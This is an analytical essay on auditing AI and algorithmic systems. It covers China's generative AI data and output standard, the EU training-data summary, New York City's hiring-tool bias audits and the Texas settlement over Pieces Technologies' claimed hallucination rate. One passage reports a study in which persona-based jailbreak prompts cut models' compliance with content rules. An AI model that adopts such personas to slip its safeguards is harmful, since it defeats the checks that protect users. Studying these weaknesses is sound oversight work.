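Before collecting any data, the provider examines a random sample from each proposed source, which may be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the provider must not collect from that source. After collection it samples again, and if the share exceeds 5%, it must not train on the data. The second check can catch a supplier whose delivered data is worse than its samples. The standard does not set a size for these samples. An assessor later reads at least 10% of the records to confirm that the provider dropped the sources that failed.

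The provider must then filter all the remaining data, using keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) or manual checks. Two measurements follow, and the provider must pass both for each type of data, such as text or images:

- People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean.
- Software inspects at least 10% of the data, also chosen at random, and at least 98% must be clean.

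The standard doesn't explain why the software check has to show a better result than the manual one. One likely reason is that software misses some bad items. If it catches only half of them and raises no false alarms, it will find 2% when the true figure is 4%. The standard also doesn't rule out using the same classifier to filter the data and to measure the result. The classifier would then find almost nothing, because it has already removed everything it can recognise. These weaknesses make the manual sample more informative than the software check.

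Assessors also check where the data came from. The records they need depend on how the provider obtained it.

| Origin of the data | Record the provider must hold | What the assessor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Compliance with the licence, or an authorisation | At least 10% of the datasets |
| Collected by the provider | Time and source of collection | At least 1,000 items, plus 100 to look for content whose owners had forbidden collection |
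| Bought | Contract, the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, and proof that the provider reviewed them | At least 10% of the transactions |
| Users' input | The users' authorisation | At least 10% of the data or 1,000 items |

The records check fails if even one sampled item lacks a record. If all 1,000 sampled items have records, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of data without them. The check for forbidden content covers only 100 items, so a clean result is compatible with up to 3% of the collected data coming from websites that had prohibited crawling.

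Assessors examine a further 4,000 items for personal information. Wherever they find it, the provider must show that the person consented or that the law allows its use on other grounds. The rules for labelling training data are stricter. Labellers must pass an assessment, nobody may review their own work on the same task, and a reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model's answers safer.

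Two companion standards, GB/T 45674 on labelling and GB/T 45652 on training data, took effect on the same day. The 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), would require a record of origin for every sample, such as a web address or dataset name. If a source later turned out to be unlawful, a provider could use these records to find and delete everything that came from it. It is hard to confirm whether the final version keeps this rule, because CSET (2025), the Georgetown University research centre that translated these documents, had found no public full text of either standard by December 2025. A seller's preview of the final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training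 and fine-tuning data* (2025), has much the same chapter headings as the draft but does not show the requirements.

### What 4,000 items can show

A 4% limit allows 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. Any sample will differ a little from the whole dataset by chance, and the standard error measures by how much:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031

The standard error is 0.31 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is about 0.6 points. A sample with 160 bad items is compatible with a true rate of about 3.4% to 4.6%.

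This test works well for common defects. A dataset with 3.5% bad items would pass about 96% of the time, while one with 4.5% would pass only about 7% of the time. The size of the dataset hardly matters, since a random sample of 4,000 items gives about as precise an estimate of the rate for ten billion items as for a million. A regulator that wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was below 4% would have to lower the limit from 160 bad items to 139.

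The calculation assumes that the provider draws one sample honestly, but the standard doesn't require providers to report samples they discard. The standard also doesn't define an "item". If one paragraph of a twenty-paragraph web page is bad, the whole page counts as one bad item, but if the provider first splits the page into paragraphs, only one item in twenty is bad.

Even a low defect rate can leave many bad items in a large dataset. At 4%, a dataset of five billion items would contain 200 million. The pass rate also treats all defects alike, so a rude remark about someone's home province counts as much as an image of child abuse.

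### Harms too rare for a sample

LAION-5B is a public dataset of 5.85 billion images with captions, which developers used to train image generators including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that it included about 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse. That is about one image in 1.8 million. The expected number in a random sample of 4,000 is

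4,000 × 3,200 / 5,850,000,000 ≈ 0.0022

so the chance that the sample includes even one is roughly 1 in 450. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, an auditor would need about 5.5 million images. Even then, one bad image in 5.5 million would not come close to breaching a 4% limit.

Drawing the sample from suspicious material helps less than one might expect. If a classifier ranked all the images by how likely they were to be unsafe, and all 3,200 fell in the worst 1%, a sample of 4,000 from that 1% would have only about a one in five chance of including any of them.

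Thiel found the images by matching files against databases of images that child protection organisations have already identified. The databases store each image as a hash, a short code that software computes from the file. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Thiel took the images that LAION's own classifier had rated as probably unsafe and compared their hashes with the databases. He then looked for further images that closely resembled the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection verified finds. Viewing such pictures is illegal in many countries, and with this method researchers did not have to. The total is probably too low, because many links in the dataset had stopped working and the search concentrated on images already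 rated unsafe.

A computer can check every file in a dataset against a list of hashes of known images, so it can find those images even when they are rare. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024, having removed 2,236 links after matching against lists from child protection groups. But this method detects only images that someone has already reported. Finding new images, including AI-generated ones, requires a classifier that searches the whole dataset and a trained person who examines what it flags.

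The Chinese standard requires providers to filter all their data but does not require them to use hash lists. Its rules on origin might have helped more in this case. LAION-5B is a list of links to pictures, and the standard treats whatever a provider downloads through such a list as data the provider collected itself. The provider would have had to record where each picture came from and apply the 5% check to the source. A website with one illegal image among thousands of harmless ones would still have passed.

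### What the model must and must not refuse

The output tests use a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which the provider must update at least once a month. The assessor draws two random samples of 1,000 questions. People judge the model's answers to one sample, and software judges the answers to the other. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A model's result depends heavily on which risks its bad answers fall under. In a bank of 2,000 questions with only the minimum number on each risk, the two risks in the accuracy group would have 40 questions in total, or 2% of the bank. A model that got all 40 wrong could still score 98%. The eight risks in the political group would have at least 400 questions, or 20%, so a model that got them all wrong would fail.

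For accuracy in general, the standard calls for "technical measures" to reduce errors. This is a process control, which the assessor checks by reading the documentation to see whether such measures exist. The standard includes no test of how often a model hallucinates and sets no acceptable rate, so a chatbot can pass while regularly inventing court cases or drug doses. This may change. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the industry ministry had begun recruiting companies to build a benchmark of 31 risks that would also address hallucination rates. The centre said existing frameworks did not meet the need.

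Two further question banks test refusals. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the political and discrimination groups. The other has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and may refuse no more than 5% of those from the second. Without the second limit, a model could pass by refusing everything.

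All these questions are straightforward. Bit Wise noted that the 2024 draft did not require testers to try to trick the model, and the final method still consists of drawing questions from a bank. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such tricks in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. When they told models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse, the share of answers that complied with the regulations fell from 97% to 91% for Chinese models and from 89% to 61% for the other models.

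Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that CAC officials supplement the provider's results with their own tests, asking models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. The provider must repeat its own assessment after an "important" update, but the standard does not define which updates are important.

### Europe's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

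In the European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary, providers report the types of data they used and their approximate size. They must name the large public datasets and describe data they licensed, collected from users or generated with AI. For web data, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

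The EU AI Act's duty to summarize training data does not require sampling or limit bad content. Under the Act's preamble, the EU's AI Office should check that providers have met the duty, but not go through the training data work by work for copyright. Most websites will fall outside the top 10% listed in the summary, so the owner of a small one usually cannot learn from it whether a model used its pages.

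But only the European summary is public. If a provider names LAION-5B in it and a researcher later finds illegal images in that dataset, anyone can tell that the model has a problem. In China, only the company and the officials who read its file would know. A regulator could require both the Chinese audit, which is better at showing how much of a dataset is bad, and the European summary, which makes it easier for outsiders to find problems the provider missed.

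### Whether an outsider can check

Both approaches depend on the provider describing its data truthfully. Researchers have tried to test such descriptions from the model itself, with mixed results.

The best-known method is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in its training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on more confidently, so unusually high confidence is a clue. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of the method on models whose training data is public. In most settings the guesses were barely better than chance. Large models are typically trained on each text only once or a few times, which leaves little trace, and many texts outside the training data closely resemble texts inside it.

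Jie Zhang and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To present such a guess as evidence, an accuser needs to know how often the method would wrongly flag a model that was not trained on the text. Measuring this rate would require an otherwise identical model trained without the text, which the accuser does not have.

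They recommend planting evidence in advance. Suppose a website owner generates 1,000 random strings of characters, publishes one on the site and keeps the other 999 secret. If the model was not trained on the site, the published string is no more likely than the others to be among the ten that the model predicts best, so treating that result as evidence of training carries a 1% chance of a false accusation. A long passage that the model reproduces word for word is also sound evidence. Both methods can show that a text was in the training data, but they can't confirm a provider's claim that it excluded a source.

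Checking a whole dataset requires the provider's help. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that the provider hand over the training data in the order it was used, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. A verifier can rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the results match. It can also test whether each saved copy fits unusually well the data that, according to the record, it was just trained on, since models briefly fit recent data better. In their experiments, these checks exposed many kinds of false record. The checks are likely to work best against large falsehoods, since a few thousand undeclared images among billions would hardly change the model. They also require access that the public doesn't have.

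Regulators are in a better position because Article 19 of the Chinese law requires providers to explain the sources and types of their training data to inspectors and to supply the necessary data and technical help. A regulator could use these powers to ask for a training record of this kind.

### How far Chinese firms comply

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese models follow the rules on output. Cui and colleagues put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models and had three AI models judge the answers against the February 2024 predecessor of the standard. The judges' majority verdict matched that of legal experts on 98.8% of a sample of 249 questions. Chinese models complied more often than the others in all six categories, with the widest gaps on the constitution and on socialist values. Newer Chinese models such as Qwen3 (98%) and Kimi-K2 (97%) scored well above older ones such as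 Yi-34B (73%). *Controlling information in the age of AI* likewise found that three Chinese chatbots kept strictly to the official line on sensitive subjects.

But acceptable answers are weak evidence about training data, because later training and filters can produce them even when a model's dataset is badly sourced. Five of the 11 foreign models that Cui and colleagues tested also met the threshold. They included models from the Claude and GPT families, whose American developers had little reason to audit their data by Chinese rules.

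There is little public evidence about the training data itself beyond what insiders say. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on provenance and copyright are difficult to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies can train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator. The standard lets providers have an outside agency run the tests, but industry insiders said in 2024 that almost none did. Alibaba argued publicly that year for looser control of training data and more reliance on restricting outputs, which suggests that the data rules burdened companies that tried to follow them.

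There are also signs that regulators are strict. NetEase, a technology company, told clients that provincial regulators often want better scores than the standard requires, and recommended 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has an interest in making the rules sound demanding. Stu Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that specialised agencies had been set up to help companies pass the test. Both accounts concern the test questions and answers, which officials can check with a test account. They cannot see the dataset that way, and the CAC publishes no results from the 4,000-item samples.

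## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit every year. The city sets no pass mark for the audit, unlike China, which sets one for training data but publishes no results.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. As written, the law is stricter than the EU's approach, which will let most makers of hiring tools assess their own products.

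The duty falls on employers, although most lease their tools from software vendors. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. Vendors often commission an audit and share it with their customers. DCWP allows this, but the employer is still responsible if the audit is missing or out of date.

Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool, and name the qualifications it will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of daily fines at the top rate would total $547,500.

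### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 18 of 100 in another, the second group's ratio is

0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60

For tools that only give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

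US regulators and employers have long judged such figures by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that grew out of federal guidelines. A ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate whether a selection method has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group even if it looks neutral. In the example, the second group would need 24 selections to reach 0.80. The ratio alone does not prove or rule out disparate impact.

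Local Law 144 uses the same formula but sets no acceptance threshold. DCWP confirms in its official answers to employers' questions that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.10 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still break federal, state or city anti-discrimination laws, which other agencies enforce.

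Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a gap that doesn't show up in the broader categories. DCWP's 2023 rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82, just above four-fifths. But only three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so Asian women have a ratio of 0.33.

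Chance can move the ratio a long way in groups this small. In another of the rule's examples, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Even in the example with 100 applicants per group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.36 to 1.00, so the data barely rule out equal treatment. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.51 and 0.71. The rule doesn't require auditors to publish an interval.

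Partly for this reason, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this exception removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

### Where the data comes from

An audit normally uses historical data, the records of how the tool has treated real applicants. The rule allows two alternatives.

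| Data | When an employer may rely on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own records | Whenever there are enough of them | Some groups may have too few applicants |
| Records pooled from several employers | If it contributed its own records, or has never used the tool | Bias at one employer can disappear in the average |
| Test data | If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit | DCWP sets no requirements for how to create it |

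Pooling data from several companies can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants at one company, a ratio of 0.50. At the other companies in the pool, it selects 360 of 900 applicants from each group. The pooled rates are 40% and 38%, and the published ratio is 0.95. The companies in a pool don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reported on a Stanford study of tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

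Auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex from a name or with software, so they depend on what applicants disclose. They must report how many people they left out because this information was missing. DCWP has never defined "statistically significant". An employer may restrict its records to one region or period if the summary explains the choice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. According to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor the auditor it hires typically has direct access to the vendor's software or training data, so an audit can consist of little more than calculations from a table of outcomes.

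### What the audit leaves out

The audit's most important omission is validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but its ratios would tend to be close to 1.00 in any large audit. A low ratio also doesn't show that the tool misjudged anyone, because the audit never compares the tool's choices with applicants' qualifications.

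The required categories also exclude disability and age. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle the first federal case over algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. The calculations New York requires wouldn't have exposed this age bias. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also criticize the range of groups the law covers, its data requirements and the impact ratio itself. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for these audits.

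The scoring rate can also miss disparities among the highest scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. An employer that interviews only the twenty highest scorers could still interview only men.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the client

The rule disqualifies an auditor who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the vendor or for an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule still allows an auditor to advise the vendor on a different product shortly before the audit, or to take a job there soon afterward.

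The rule doesn't mention the audit fee, which presumably isn't a forbidden financial interest, since otherwise only unpaid auditors would qualify. The client chooses the auditor, supplies the data, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor the next year. An auditor who questions a choice of dates that suits the client, or insists on separate figures for each job, risks losing the contract to a more lenient competitor. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, so it can't revoke a lenient auditor's licence.

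The fixed formula limits how far an auditor can favour a client, and anyone can recalculate the ratios from the published counts. But outsiders can't check the records behind those counts. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution which found that both regulated firms and their third-party auditors had fabricated data. A city could weaken auditors' incentive to favour clients by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund that employers contribute to, but New York does neither.

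### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 Cornell University students search for audits from 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students worked between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list that consisted mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results provide little evidence about jobs that don't require a degree.

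| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Notices were even easier to miss, because employers can email them to applicants and the students didn't apply.

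Many employers may also have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, a company needs an audit if it chooses whom to interview by giving a CV-scoring tool's score 40% of the weight, and experience and a recruiter's rating 30% each. It wouldn't need one if it gave the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. Only the company knows the weights, and it doesn't need anyone's approval to decide that the law doesn't apply.

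Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but can't calculate what share of covered employers comply.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.80, but audit workers interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.80. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. This evidence that employers hide bad results is only indirect, but they have a clear motive to do so. A low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination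 case can cost far more than the city's fines.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

DCWP could have used its powers to find out what the students could not. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings on 2 December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective".

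DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and received only two about hiring tools in that time, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better routing would solve only part of the problem, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, or how much its score counted.

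DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the public summaries. These are unproven, but the difference suggests that DCWP's review was superficial. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

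In reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because most test complaints were misrouted. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who report these details, work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement.

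### Whether a weak law is a useful first step

Wright and colleagues still credit the law with creating a market for auditors and making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding the tools even without enforcement. The New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, presents the law in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) as an example of local governments acting in the absence of broad national legislation.

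This defence is flawed because using fewer automated tools does not necessarily reduce discrimination. The recruiters who replace them may be more biased, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions. The city's law also lets an employer that fears a bad result easily avoid the audit by lowering the score's weight on paper.

Wright and colleagues would instead have the law cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They also propose a public repository for audits and suggest a minimum impact ratio. The wider definition seems the most valuable of these changes, because a minimum ratio would have little effect if employers could still opt out of measuring it.

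### Changes in 2026

The city had adopted none of these ideas by August 2026, when DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official guide for employers and applicants, still described the original duties. Enforcement has changed more. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

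A bill introduced in 2026 would create a city AI office with a complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. The law appears to stem from the Council's *Introduction 1066* (2024), which dealt with the city's civil service rather than private employers.

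Other states have borrowed from New York's law without adopting its audit requirement. Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants about the tool and its data but not to commission an audit. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test and keep good records. In New York, by contrast, publishing an unfavourable audit mainly gives an employer's opponents evidence against it.

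## Texas and Pieces Technologies: checking a claimed hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Pieces devised the measure itself, as no law prescribed a formula like the one New York requires for bias audits. In September 2024 Texas announced a settlement with the company over the figure, which was "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024).

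### The claim and the settlement

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time. Pieces Technologies (2023) had announced in August 2023 that its software had written more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 patients in seven months. The company said that its severe hallucination rate was less than 0.1% and that it guaranteed this by contract. Texas challenged a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower. In a million summaries, a rate of 0.1% would allow up to 1,000 severe errors, compared with ten at the rate Texas challenged.

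Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law, although Pieces sold to hospitals rather than patients, as Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* points out. The Act allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024), but the settlement included no fine. Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024) reports that the two sides submitted the settlement to a district court for approval in late August 2024 and that its obligations run through 2029.

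When Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, its main duty is to publish what the metric means and how it was calculated. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated statements about its products' accuracy or testing. It must tell customers the types of data and models it used for training, the products' intended uses and known limits, and which misuses make errors more likely. The state monitors compliance.

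Pieces can ask to end the settlement after one year. Possible grounds include its record of compliance and new industry standards for measuring AI output, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*. Smarter Technologies, a Dallas company, has since bought Pieces and used its technology in a new clinical product, as Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution* reports.

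Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal, in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that its hallucination rate was accurate. It complained that the state's press release had raised patient safety and the public interest, while the agreement dealt only with how the company reported its rate. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a good reason to publish the definition, because a hospital could not otherwise know what "severe" meant.

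The public evidence doesn't show who was right. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation consisted of an interview and extensive documents about the company's classification system and calculations. The attorney general's office did not answer the outlet's questions about its methods, and its press release gives no error rate of its own. Investigators may have measured errors, or they may only have found the company's evidence insufficient.

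Like New York's law, the settlement sets no acceptance threshold. Pieces could advertise a 5% hallucination rate and comply, as long as the figure was accurate and the company disclosed how it defined and calculated the rate.

### What it would take to check

By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 requires reviewing about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one doctor. Two minutes is probably far too little. Clinical Trials Arena reports that a well-trained clinician in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, the review would take 460,000 hours.

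Pieces used a method that takes much less work. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random and a second AI compares them with the medical records. If the second AI flags a possible severe hallucination, a physician reviews the summary and corrects it. However, the physician never sees an error that the second AI misses, so the measured rate will be slightly too low if that AI catches 90% of severe errors and a hundred times too low if it catches 1%.

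An auditor could test the second AI by planting severe errors in 300 summaries and counting how many it flags. If it flags all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such errors. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own mistakes, since a wrong drug name may be much easier to catch than a missing "not". The second AI could then screen 300,000 real summaries, and physicians would read only the ones it flagged. If it flagged 1%, they would have 3,000 to read, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each or 4,600 hours at 92 minutes each.

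If reviewers miss half of the severe errors, the check requires twice as many clean summaries. If they also mistakenly flag one sound summary in 10,000 as a severe error, they will report about 30 false alarms in 300,000 summaries, while the advertised rate allows only three real errors. A second reviewer would therefore have to confirm every reported error.

The summaries are not fully independent of each other either. In the 2023 figures, Pieces wrote about 14 per patient, so 300,000 summaries would cover fewer than 22,000 patients. A mistake that the software copied from one day's summary to the next would be counted several times, while a patient with a simple history could add 14 summaries that were easy to get right.

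### What doctors found when they counted

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful published comparison in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, usually changing the instructions or the sequence of steps between experiments.

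Fifty doctors took part in the review. Two doctors checked each note sentence for support in the transcript, and each transcript sentence for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
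| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The rate that Pieces advertised covers only hallucinations, so a summary that left out a patient's penicillin allergy would not raise the rate.

Major hallucinations appeared in 0.65% of the sentences, about 650 times the rate Pieces advertised. A gap this large is a good reason to ask for the evidence. It doesn't prove that Pieces was wrong, because its software did a different task with different safeguards, and the company may have defined severity more narrowly.

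The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments, not the error rate of any one product. One experiment started from a deliberately poor note, and another used notes written by clinicians. The two best set-ups were each tested on 25 notes. One produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues describe such results as better than human performance. But finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 12% of notes, and the main human figures come from a different study. In their own comparison, clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving.

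Later studies have found very different rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, gives hallucination rates of 1.47% to 61.6% for medical summaries. Of the 30 studies in a review it cites, only one analysed the risk to patients and only two tested the model on data from outside the institutions that developed it. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23–25% in four models that summarised reports on the removal of blood clots from stroke patients. Nearly half of those errors were about which side of the body the vessel was on.

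Evidence from hospital use is more encouraging. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 discharges in which physicians used the AI's text in 57% of their final notes. The main concern was missing details, which is consistent with the results from Asgari and colleagues.

### One error in 100,000 of what?

The advertising that Texas quoted gives no unit for "1 per 100,000". The company's 2023 announcement counted errors per summary, but a vendor could also count them per sentence or per patient. The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged 29 sentences, and Pieces wrote about 14 summaries per patient. With those figures, and with each error in a different summary and patient, the same claim could mean any of the following:

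| Unit of the claim | Summaries with a severe error | Patients with a severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 250 |
| Summary | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Patient | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 100,000 |

A hospital would also need to know whether the count includes errors that a physician corrected. Those errors bear on the model's reliability, but they don't reach the doctors and nurses. If physicians correct errors only in the sampled summaries, a rate that leaves out corrected errors doesn't apply to the rest.

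The definition of "severe" can change the result even more. Asgari and colleagues class a hallucination as "major" if it *could* affect diagnosis or treatment. Abridge, another company that sells AI-written clinical notes, requires most clinicians to agree that the error "would most likely" harm care. Asgari and colleagues also use a separate scale of harm, on which "major" means consequences such as one patient's death or permanent incapacity. If only one in a hundred of the hallucinations they classed as major met that stricter test, the reported rate would fall a hundredfold without any improvement in the software.

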